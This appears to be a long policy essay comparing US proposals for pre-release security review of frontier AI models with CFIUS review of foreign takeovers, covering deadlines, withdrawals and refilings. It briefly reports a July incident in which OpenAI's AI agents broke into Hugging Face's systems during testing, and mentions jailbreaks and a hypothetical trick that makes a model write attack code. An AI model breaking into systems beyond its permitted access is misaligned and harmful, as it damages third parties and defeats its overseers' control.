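The FRONTIER Act is a strong alternative to review before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the summer of 2026. It relies on audits, safety assessments and incident reports. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", but developers would not have to wait for a government review before each release. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte.

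House Democrats also had to decide which committee would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special panel, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Gottheimer still listed national security and critical infrastructure among the subjects the new Congress could legislate on early.

### CFIUS and the two bills compared

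The House bill is the only one of the three that gives the company a right to proceed when the government is late.

| | CFIUS | 2024 Senate bill | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | CFIUS accepts a notice of a covered transaction, or opens a case itself | The developer sends notice and its test results before deployment; the Under Secretary may then open a review | The developer plans to release a covered model, or to deploy one after substantial changes |
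| **Clock** | 45-day review, 45-day investigation (15 more in extraordinary circumstances) and 15 days for the President | 90 days from acceptance of the notice, then 5 days to report the result; up to 90 days each for a second review and an appeal | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| **Decider** | CFIUS clears a deal or sets conditions; only the President can prohibit it | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety, with appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | The NSA reviews the model and makes recommendations that the developer must generally carry out |
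| **Standard** | Risk to national security from a foreign person; to prohibit a deal, the President needs credible evidence and must find other laws inadequate | Insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk to national security | Capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| **Missed deadline** | No automatic clearance and no safe harbour | The bill states no consequence for missing the 90 days | The developer may deploy |

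## The case against copying CFIUS for AI

Some opponents of a CFIUS-style review want developers to keep showing their models to the government voluntarily. Others agree that Congress should require review but want a different kind of body to conduct it.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Supporters of voluntary review have a working arrangement to defend. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

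They had 60 days to design a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The testing process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model next.

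The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. Under other parts of the order, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, and CISA must speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. Early access is meant to give both agencies more time for this work.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only section 3, so officials kept whatever powers they had under other laws.

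The order is narrower than the two bills because its threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone. The order would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but had only ordinary hacking skills. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests for biological and chemical risks under separate voluntary agreements with developers.

An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days, the same length as the review in the 2024 Senate bill. Trump had planned to sign the draft on 21 May but decided not to over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found no other substantive difference between the draft and the order.

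### Cooperation without a statute

The simplest argument for leaving the law alone is that developers already cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models to test before release since 2024, and other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that this access gives the government time to find threats and respond. The article appeared a month before the order, when the White House was considering a review that would in effect have required its approval.

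Later events provided more evidence for a voluntary approach. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for government review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused some internal training and held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. When a developer voluntarily holds back a model, the public gets the benefit of a government hold without a new law.

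OpenAI tightened its safeguards after a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified the same gap in the order. If a major developer declines to take part, the government may learn nothing about its models, and the review may be too short to reveal the risks even for those that do.

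Advocates of voluntary review could point out that most companies that file with CFIUS have no duty to do so. Supporters of the CFIUS model can answer that those companies file to get safe harbour. The order offers none, and its final section rules out any legally enforceable right against the government. It also doesn't penalise developers that stay out. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, thought such developers might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners, but that is a much weaker incentive than the risk of a forced sale.

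### Competition with China

A mandatory wait would apply to American developers while their Chinese competitors kept releasing models. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Claims Journal reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly his AI czar, called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

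The argument is strongest when a rival has already caught up. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that is as good at finding software flaws as an American one, holding back the American model does little to protect anyone, and its developer may lose customers. The 2024 Senate bill handles this case badly because its baseline leaves out other covered models.

Supporters of the bill did try to address competition. The U.S. Senate text includes a "sense of Congress" that the American industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries and that new requirements should not bar new entrants. But developers cannot enforce that provision.

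A better reply is that a short review does little harm while American models lead, and allows time for repairs. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, the same as the order, so a developer already in the voluntary process would face little extra delay unless the NSA used its extension. Trump's objection to a 90-day draft is therefore a stronger argument against the Senate bill than against the House bill. A compulsory review would, however, stop a developer from releasing early if a rival moved first, which the voluntary process allows.

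### Officials with leverage over developers

Loesel worries most about what officials could do with the power to refuse a release. A developer earns nothing from a new model until it can sell it, so an administration that controls the release date can demand concessions. It might first ask for guardrails against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

Loesel cites China as a warning. Its government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI to the public. Loesel says the registry began as a light requirement and became a licensing system when regulators withheld approval until they were satisfied with both a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values".

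American officials have also clashed with Anthropic over policy. The company wanted to restrict what the Pentagon could do with its models, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. If those officials had been voting on Anthropic's next release, the company would have had reason to doubt that they would judge the model on its risks alone.

The usual answer is that a statute can limit the grounds for review. The two bills list the dangers officials may examine, and none concerns political opinions, whereas China's rules for generative AI reviews covered content from the start. CFIUS's history is less reassuring, because the committee has interpreted "national security" more broadly over time. But Congress made the largest expansions of CFIUS's authority openly, by statute, rather than through the gradual drift that Loesel fears.

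Supporters can also point out that officials had leverage without a statute. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in June in *What Should Be Done* that the order had created compulsory licensing in practice. OpenAI was limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request, and Ball thought even the administration didn't know what a developer had to do to get approval. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepted that security review before release was reasonable in principle, but in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) she objected to discretion without published thresholds, time limits or accountability.

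Loesel could reply that these events prove his point, because officials used the leverage they had and a statute would give them more. This is hard to dismiss because courts cannot review the President's findings in a CFIUS case, and under the 2024 Senate bill a developer would appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who belongs to the same administration as the reviewer. A company that officials disliked would want an independent judge, and Congress would have to depart from the CFIUS model to provide one.

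### Whether anyone can approve a model

A government review may also imply more assurance than reviewers can provide. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compared AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to become safe. On this view, nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and the useful purpose of early access is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities. The government can get that head start without deciding whether to approve the model.

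CFIUS clears a deal when it finds no unresolved national security concern, and the 2024 bill would have reviewers decide only whether a developer had sufficiently mitigated five kinds of risk. Neither standard requires proof that a deal or model is safe in general, but judging an AI model's risks is still hard. A test can show that a model helps with a dangerous task, but if the model doesn't help, the testers may just not have found the right way to ask. In a CFIUS case, much of the evidence about the buyer, such as its ownership and contracts, exists before the review starts, while reviewers of a model would have to produce much of their evidence during the review.

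### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser, a technology and security analyst, thinks the voluntary approach has already failed. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) took this as proof that officials will act when a model alarms them, and that without a proper process they will use whatever law is available. He also argued that competition with China is a reason to have such a process, because sudden shutdowns lead foreign customers to see American models as unreliable when Chinese alternatives are cheaper and nearly as good.

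Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would have 30 days to review a model before release, with third-party validation and written findings. If a threat were credible and acute, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order to reduce the risk. Independent validation would follow, and the agency would have to make a written determination within 30 days.

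The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Courts could review the result. Remedies would vary with the danger. A narrow jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) might require only a repair and monitoring.

Suppose a security company reports that a simple trick makes a released model write working attack code. Rasser's agency would have three days to check the report, and could then order the developer to block the requests involved while independent testers repeated the experiment. The order would have to end if the testers couldn't reproduce the problem. Otherwise, the agency would have to give written reasons, which the developer could challenge in court.

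Rasser argues that Congress has two separate tasks, to create a competent evaluator and to grant legal power to act on its findings. Officials would have to stretch old laws if Congress created only the evaluator, and would issue orders based on unchecked claims if it granted only the power. Supporters of the CFIUS model can reply that the takeover statute already combines the two, because CFIUS analyses the risk and the President can prohibit the deal, and that CFIUS also prefers conditions to prohibition.

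The choice of CAISI as the core is open to doubt. Rasser concedes to CAISI's critics that the agency's remit has changed with the administration and that the Commerce Secretary can replace its leaders. According to Ball, senior officials fired a new director within days of hiring him, and CAISI staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic released its Mythos model. Rasser proposes giving the agency's leaders fixed terms and protecting its budget. Until Congress does that and CAISI hires enough specialists, the NSA looks better prepared for the work, which is a reason to prefer the House bill.

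Like the House bill, Rasser's plan would allow a model's release if the government takes too long to review it, so both risk releasing a dangerous model because it was hard to test.

### An industry-funded watchdog

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chairs CFIUS, but the AI regulator he helped design follows a different model. In July 2026 Claims Journal reported that the White House was considering his proposal for an independent body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra). Finra is a private organisation, funded by brokerage firms, that regulates those firms under authority from the SEC. Trump had not reviewed the plan, and it was unclear who would fund the new body or what tests it would run.

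Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar idea the same week. He proposed a standards body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would fund, with a board of independent technical experts to review models. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator, but that its design would determine whether it worked.

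Industry money could pay for specialists and computing power that a government office might not be able to afford. Ball wrote that he knew nobody in the Trump administration with frontier AI experience. A committee of cabinet departments would have the same problem, because the extra agencies wouldn't bring people who know how to test a model.

Supporters of government review reply that some tests need classified knowledge, as Gottheimer argued, and that a body funded by the industry may hesitate to stop its largest funder. Proposals for outside evaluation already conflict over whether the evaluator should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal oversight cannot block deployment.

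An industry body could also favour the companies that run it. Large developers could write standards that suit their own methods and that a start-up couldn't afford to meet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) warns against any new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The FRONTIER Act is a compromise between private and public oversight. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and every very large developer would have to retain one for continuing assessment. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no independent market for such assessments exists yet. ARI would have the government conduct the assessments first and gradually hand them over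 to approved private assessors, while keeping the authority to act if those assessors fail.

### Examiners inside the companies

A review just before release can miss harm that a model does earlier. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a review before public release would have come too late to prevent it. It makes sense for CFIUS to review a takeover before it closes, because the main risk usually comes after the buyer gains control. But a model may become dangerous during training, months before its developer sells it.

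*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned paper from November, would deal with this by placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check the safeguards as each model was built. The paper compares them with the federal examiners of large banks and nuclear plants, and with the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. Their job would be national security, and they would have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

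The examiners would use a hazard scale, like the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Scientific, defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. They would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, along with the safeguards required at each level. Developers could then learn during training which safeguards they would need, instead of waiting for a verdict on the finished model.

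ARI also proposes government examiners, who would check developers against binding federal standards. OpenAI has accepted a voluntary version, promising four outside evaluators "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These evaluators have access because OpenAI agreed to give it, whereas federal examiners would have a legal right to it.

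Supporters of the CFIUS model can accept examiners and still want a decision before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so someone needs the authority to block publication beforehand. The November paper proposes liability for companies that hide serious risks, but it doesn't expressly let the examiners stop a release. Examiners who work in one company for years may also come to share its assumptions. A system with both examiners and a final review before release could use the examiners' records to shorten that review, much as CFIUS accepts a shorter threat analysis for a foreign party that intelligence officials examined in the past year.

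### Where the sides part

The CFIUS record offers evidence on seven points that divide these camps:

- Whether deadlines hold. Supporters of a CFIUS-style law count on fixed deadlines to protect developers, Loesel expects any government checkpoint to become a bottleneck, and Rasser would have late orders lapse.
- Whether a law can define in advance which models need review. The 2024 bill relies on a statutory definition, the executive order on a classified threshold and the November paper on a scale that nobody has written yet.
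- Whether several agencies can decide together in time. CFIUS pools the knowledge of nine voting members, while Rasser and the Finra camp would each put one specialised body in charge.
- Whether officials can hold back a model for secret reasons. De Mooy wants public thresholds even if the tests stay classified, but the administration has not published its framework.
- Whether officials can fix the problem later if a developer skips review. The answer matters most to the voluntary side, which would let developers stay out.
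- Whether conditions can replace prohibition. Rasser would match the remedy to the danger, but conditions work only if the developer can still control the model after release.
- What the wait would cost a developer. Trump judged 90 days too long and accepted 30, and the 2024 bill's supporters think a developer can plan around 90.

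## Whether the deadlines hold: withdrawal, refiling and talks before filing

CFIUS meets the legal time limits on most notices, but a single deal can take several notices. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices they filed in 2025 and submitted a new notice in 51 of those cases, according to CFIUS's latest annual report. Each new notice starts another 45-day review. Companies also spend weeks on drafts before CFIUS accepts a notice, and the 105-day timetable doesn't include those weeks. If a law copied this timetable for AI models, developers could likewise restart the review by refiling, and time spent on drafts could go uncounted.

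### Why companies withdraw a notice

When an investigation nears its end with a national security concern unresolved, the companies can accept any conditions CFIUS has proposed, let CFIUS refer the deal to the President, or ask to withdraw their filing.

A referral to the President is risky for the parties. The President has to announce the decision publicly, and courts cannot review the findings behind it. A buyer that a President has named as a security threat may also struggle with its next American deal. Withdrawing the filing lets the parties keep seeking approval, usually without publicity.

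Companies request the withdrawal, but CFIUS often prompts them to. In most of the 2025 withdrawals, CFIUS had already told the companies that their deal posed a national security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. Withdrawals also give CFIUS more time to look for conditions that might reduce the risk, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) noted. They can also move a decision to a more convenient date. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel refiled in September 2024, which pushed the decision on their deal past the presidential election.

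Some parties withdraw simply because a material change to the deal requires a new notice, or because the buyer has lost interest for commercial reasons.

Companies withdrew 536 notices between 2016 and 2025 after an investigation had begun, while Presidents decided only nine cases. The threat of referral to the President therefore affects many more deals than actual referrals do.

### How a refiling restarts the clock

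Once CFIUS has accepted a notice, the companies can withdraw it only with CFIUS's approval. CFIUS can attach temporary protections to that approval, which matters if the buyer already has access to something sensitive. A refiling usually goes like this:

1. CFIUS tells the companies that it still has a national security concern, typically during the investigation.
2. The companies ask in writing to withdraw. If CFIUS agrees, the case ends without a decision.
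3. The companies update the notice and file it again. They can keep negotiating with CFIUS in the meantime.
4. CFIUS accepts the new notice, and a new 45-day review begins. If the concern remains at the end of it, another 45-day investigation follows.

A deal that uses two full cycles takes 180 days, or 195 if the President then decides it. If the Treasury extended both investigations, the 195 days would become 225. These totals exclude any days between the withdrawal and the acceptance of the new filing, and the law doesn't limit how often companies can refile.

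When companies refile a deal, the second cycle is seldom much shorter than the first, even though CFIUS has already studied it. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Treasury Department Releases 2023 CFIUS Annual Report*, successive reviews also tend to run to their 45-day deadlines.

### The weeks before day 1

In the earlier example of a European manufacturer buying a sensor company, 35 days passed between the first draft and the start of the review. CFIUS met both of its 10-business-day limits, and the companies needed only one draft.

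CFIUS usually answers faster than that. In 2025 it took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft notice and 3.44 to accept a formal one. So the companies' own work, such as tracing the buyer's owners or finding missing contracts, probably takes up most of the time before day 1. But the averages don't show how many drafts a typical deal needed, and they exclude days when government funding had lapsed.

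Draft notices can save time later. CFIUS rejected only three notices in 2025, which suggests that companies fix most defects before the review starts. The draft stage also has no time limit, so officials can start asking questions before their 45 days begin.

Short declarations have a similar delay. CFIUS took an average of 6.87 calendar days to accept one in 2025, up from 4.2 in 2024, according to White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*. A company that expected an answer in 30 days probably got it in about 37.

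The Treasury is now moving more of the work ahead of filing. Under its Known Investor Program, CFIUS would collect information from willing foreign investors before they file a particular deal. *Treasury Issues Request for Information on CFIUS Known Investor Program* invited comments until 18 March 2026. The programme could save frequent investors from answering the same questions repeatedly. It could also make CFIUS look faster than it is, because the time investors spend on it would not count towards any deadline.

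### Lattice and MoneyGram

Two Chinese purchases show how much refiling can prolong a case. Both came before FIRRMA, when the review of one notice could last at most 90 days, including 15 for the President's decision.

Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon maker of programmable chips, agreed on 3 November 2016 to sell itself for $1.3 billion to Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm backed by Chinese government money. The companies withdrew and refiled their notice in March 2017 and again in June. On 1 September, Lattice disclosed that CFIUS planned to recommend against the deal and that the companies would take their case to the President. President Trump prohibited the sale on 13 September, 314 days after the companies agreed to it.

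Lattice and Canyon Bridge refused to withdraw a third time or abandon the deal, which forced the government to decide. It rejected the deal within two weeks. The deadline worked once the companies stopped agreeing to extend it.

Ant Financial, the payments affiliate of the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed to buy MoneyGram, a money-transfer company in Texas, on 26 January 2017. It raised its offer to about $1.2 billion that April to beat a rival bidder. The companies withdrew and refiled their notice during the year while they looked for conditions that would satisfy CFIUS, which was reportedly worried about Americans' personal data. They gave up on 2 January 2018, 341 days after the agreement, without a presidential decision, and Ant paid MoneyGram a $30 million termination fee.

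CFIUS stopped that deal without a public order, so the President never had to make findings and the government never had to explain its reasons. An AI developer could similarly be pressured into withdrawing a model after months of talks, without ever receiving a refusal it could challenge.

### A decade of notices and withdrawals

The table comes from CFIUS's annual reports. It counts notices, so a deal that the companies refiled appears more than once.

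| Year | Notices | Investigations | Notices withdrawn | Share of notices withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 79 | 27 | 16% |
| 2017 | 237 | 172 | 74 | 31% |
| 2018 | 229 | 158 | 66 | 29% |
| 2019 | 231 | 113 | 30 | 13% |
| 2020 | 187 | 88 | 29 | 16% |
| 2021 | 272 | 130 | 74 | 27% |
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 88 | 31% |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 57 | 24% |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 23% |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 61 | 29% |

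Withdrawals fell by more than half in 2019, the first full year after FIRRMA lengthened the review from 30 days to 45. The extra 15 days may have helped, but Chinese investment was also falling. By 2022, companies were again withdrawing as large a share of notices as in 2017. The notices probably included a larger share of hard cases by then, because from 2020 companies could use declarations for many more kinds of deal.

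The next table adds what happened after withdrawal and how fast CFIUS worked. The 2024 figures come from that year's CFIUS report. For 2023, Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024) gave the time to comment on drafts, and Fenwick's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active Despite Decrease* gave the time to accept notices. The other 2023 figures come from Mondaq's *Treasury Releases CFIUS 2023 Annual Report*.

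| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices withdrawn and refiled | 43 | 42 | 51 |
| Notices withdrawn and deals abandoned | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Business days to comment on a draft (average) | 7.86 | 6.5 | 5.35 |
| Business days to accept a notice (average) | almost 5 | 2.7 | 3.44 |
| Days to close a case in the review (average) | 45.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 |
| Days to close a case in the investigation, counted from day 1 (average) | 85.8 | 87.5 | 82.8 |

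Companies refiled 25 percent of their 2025 notices, up from 20 percent in 2024. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the government shutdown probably explains both this rise and an increase in 15-day extensions from two to eight. The shutdown can't fully explain refiling, though, because the share was about as high in 2022, when JD Supra counted 68 refilings. Thompson Hine's *Treasury Releases Annual CFIUS Report 2023* (2024) gives 63 for that year, but also puts the share at 24 percent of notices, which fits the higher number.

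CFIUS rarely finishes early. Cases that ended in the review stage took an average of 45.4 days in 2025. The limit is 45 days, which can extend to the next business day. Among cases that ended in the investigation stage, the median was 91 days. If AI reviewers also used most of the time allowed, a limit of 30 or 90 days would become the usual length of a review, even for models that turned out to pose little risk.

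### The missing total

CFIUS doesn't publish the total time a deal takes from the first draft to the final outcome. Its averages count each notice separately, so they don't show how long a deal took when the companies filed two or three times. They also exclude paused days, and funding lapses stopped the deadlines for a total of more than 120 days in late 2025 and early 2026.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how many deals refile. Of the 207 notices in 2025, 37 replaced a notice from the same year, which leaves about 170 separate deals. If no deal refiled more than once, the 51 refilings mean that about 30 percent of these deals had to start again. If some did, the share is lower. For 2023, Davis Polk also removed refilings carried over from the year before, which reduced 233 notices to roughly 183 new deals.

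CFIUS's best-known measure of speed also overstates how quickly it clears full notices. In 2025 it cleared 67 percent of transactions within the first stage, but that figure includes short declarations. Of the 207 full notices, at most 90 (43 percent) finished in the 45-day review. Davis Polk criticised the equivalent figure for 2023, 66 percent, on similar grounds. That figure also left out the notices on which CFIUS had imposed conditions, none of which cleared within 45 days.

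The notices with conditions are the most useful comparison for AI, because officials would probably want changes to many of the models they reviewed. White & Case found that CFIUS resolved fewer cases involving conditions within a single review and investigation in 2024 than in 2023. A developer negotiating safeguards should therefore expect a full review and prepare for a second.

### Empty deadlines or a default that companies extend

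Critics can argue that the deadlines mean little in hard cases. In 2025, companies withdrew 58 notices after an investigation had begun, about half of all investigations. CFIUS decides both whether to clear a deal and whether to let the companies refile. Companies that agree to more time because they otherwise expect a prohibition have limited freedom to refuse.

Heifetz and Grotto (2025) blame some of the delay on how officials work. They consulted dozens of lawyers and found a strong consensus that CFIUS too often asks duplicative and unproductive questions. Officials have an incentive to show concern about even remote risks, and the questions can use up the 90 days. Lawyers now speak of "CFIUS overtime". Heifetz represents companies before CFIUS, as did most of the people they consulted, so the evidence comes from one side. But the incentive they describe is plausible, since an official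 who misses a threat is likely to face more blame than one who asks too many questions.

The other view is that the deadline is a default, which companies extend because clearance is worth the wait. Most notices never need a second cycle. Those that do often involve a real risk, and without more time CFIUS might have to refer a deal to the President when it could have gone ahead under the right conditions. From 2023 to 2025, companies withdrew and refiled 136 notices, and they withdrew 31 and abandoned the deals. Presidents decided four cases. Companies refiled some deals more than once, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they suggest that most refiled deals eventually cleared.

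The deadline also gives companies some power, even when they extend it. CFIUS has to tell them about any problem before time runs out, and they can refuse to withdraw, as Lattice and Canyon Bridge did.

Both views are probably right about different cases. A second cycle is a reasonable extension if CFIUS identified a risk by day 40 and the companies spent the next 50 days negotiating over it. But if the agencies were still asking basic questions on day 85, the deadline failed and the companies bore the delay. CFIUS doesn't publish enough to show which happened. Heifetz and Grotto would have the Treasury report how many questions CFIUS asked, when companies first learned of a concern and when the agencies first circulated draft conditions, and those dates would largely settle the argument.

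The record so far suggests that CFIUS deadlines reliably limit how long officials can spend on one notice, but not how long a contested deal can take. Supporters of an AI review law can therefore cite CFIUS when they promise developers a time limit on the review of each filing. They would have to write their own limit on the total time a contested release can take.

### The clocks in the AI bills

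The 2024 Senate bill starts its 90 days at the Under Secretary's "acceptance of written notice", but it doesn't define acceptance or set a deadline for it. The CFIUS rules do set such a deadline for companies that accept the committee's jurisdiction. The bill requires the Under Secretary to issue regulations within a year, and these could fill the gap, but it doesn't require them to limit how long the government can take to accept a notice.

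The bill doesn't mention withdrawal, but the practice could develop anyway. Suppose a review reaches day 85 and the testers still have doubts about a model's biological knowledge. The Under Secretary could tell the developer to expect a prohibition unless it withdrew its notice and filed a new one with more test results. The developer would probably agree, to avoid an official finding that its model endangers national security. A new 90-day period would begin once the Under Secretary accepted the new notice.

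Under the bill, a developer can request a second review after a prohibition, which is another way to start again. If that review also ends in prohibition, the developer can apparently request a third, because the bill sets no limit on requests. This helps a developer that has fixed the problem, but it means the process has no final date.

The longest path depends on two numbers the bill leaves open. Call the days before acceptance *A* and the number of repeat reviews *r*. Each review can take 95 days, including five to report the result, and an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce can take another 90:

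Total days = *A* + 95 × (1 + *r*) + 90

The table assumes the developer makes every request on the first possible day. The 35 days before day 1 in the last column come from the CFIUS example.

| Repeat reviews | Immediate acceptance | Acceptance after 35 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185 days | 220 days |
| One | 280 days | 315 days |
| Two | 375 days | 410 days |
| Three | 470 days | 505 days |

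Time spent improving the model between reviews would add to each total. The bill doesn't expressly ban releasing the model during the first review. If the developer did so and had to stop after a prohibition, the compulsory part of the 280-day path would be 185 days.

Review under the American AI Security Act is harder to prolong, because a developer could deploy its model if the NSA missed the deadline. But officials could still gain time by treating a submission as incomplete, unless the law or its regulations fixed when the review period starts.

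The House bill's rule on substantially modified models could also restart the review period. If the rule covered changes the NSA had recommended, a developer that made them could face a second review of up to 60 days, for a total of up to 120. Congress could exempt those changes or limit the second review to them. An exemption would be faster but riskier, because fixing one problem can introduce another.

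### Rules that would close the gaps

Congress could set the starting date with a deemed acceptance rule. A developer's notice would count as accepted after a fixed period, such as 10 business days, unless officials had sent the developer a written list of everything missing from it. Once the developer supplied those items, officials could not reject the notice for a defect they had overlooked. They could still ask questions, but doing so would not pause the review period.

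This rule would sometimes make the government start its review before it was ready. A developer could submit poor test results that technically met the listed requirements, leaving reviewers to discover the weakness later. Officials might respond by demanding far more in every notice, which would burden honest developers too. The rule would work best if the list were short and published, and if officials could reject notices containing false information.

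A cap on refilings would limit the length of the whole process. Congress might allow one new notice or repeat review for each model and then require a decision. The cap would have to apply even when the developer asked for more time. Companies request CFIUS withdrawals themselves, so a cap that developers could waive would change little.

A strict cap on refilings would hurt cases that were close to agreement. With one week left and no second chance to refile, a cautious official might prohibit a model that another month of work would have made acceptable. In 2025, CFIUS recorded 51 refilings, while companies abandoned only seven deals because they couldn't agree with CFIUS on conditions, so a strict cap could end some negotiations that would otherwise succeed. Congress could soften the cap by allowing a further extension of perhaps 30 days if a senior official stated in writing which risk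 remained and what would resolve it.

Heifetz and Grotto suggest that when CFIUS already knows a foreign investor, it should approve the investor's deals by default after 30 days unless a senior official, such as a deputy secretary, decides that the American business is too sensitive. An AI law could use the same default for a modest update to a model that has already passed review. The default would be more dangerous for a new frontier model, because nobody outside the company may have tested its abilities yet.

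Publishing how long reviews take would be the easiest of these changes. The 2024 Senate bill requires annual statistics on the number and outcomes of reviews, but not their length. Congress could also require the total time from a developer's first draft to the final decision, including paused days and every refiling. CFIUS could do this for takeovers without a new law, because the statute already lets it report any further information that helps people assess how long cases take.

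Confidentiality would be harder to protect in AI reviews than in takeover reviews. CFIUS handles a few hundred filings a year, so it can publish averages that hide individual deals. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a report that one review took 210 days could reveal which model had run into trouble, and perhaps help attackers work out where to look for a weakness. The government could publish a model's review timeline only after the model is released, and include models that are never released only in averages over several years.

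## Whether the duty to file can be defined in advance

A review deadline doesn't help a company much if it can't tell whether it has to file. All CFIUS filings were voluntary for more than 40 years. Since 2018 CFIUS has had to define which deals companies must file, and its current rule relies mainly on export-control lists. Companies can usually apply the rule before they sign a deal. Some of the tests that Congress and the White House have proposed for AI would be much harder to apply to a model that a developer is still planning.

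### From listed industries to export licences

Kilcrease thought voluntary filing had generally worked well, but a buyer who wants to avoid attention can forgo safe harbour by not filing. Mandatory filing lets CFIUS see more of the deals likely to raise security concerns.

CFIUS started with a pilot programme, which took effect on 10 November 2018. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) explains that the programme required declarations for certain foreign investments in American businesses that made or developed critical technologies. The duty also depended on the industry, and the government listed 27 industries by their statistical classification codes. The permanent regulations of February 2020 kept this approach.

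Under the industry list, a company that made a critical technology for general sale could fall outside the duty to file even if some of its customers were in listed industries, because it had not designed the product specifically for them. The regulations still contain an example with that reasoning, although the Treasury dropped the list in October 2020. A company that relied on the example today could wrongly conclude that it didn't have to file.

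The new test is whether the American company would need government authorisation to export its critical technology to the investor or to certain of the investor's owners. According to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Final Regulations Revising Declaration Requirement for Certain Critical Technology Transactions* (2020), this means a licence or other authorisation under any of the four main US export-control regimes. The test applies even if the company has no plans to export anything. An investor with a board seat may learn things that the company would need a licence to send overseas, so the filing rule and export controls address a similar risk.

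### The test applied to a start-up

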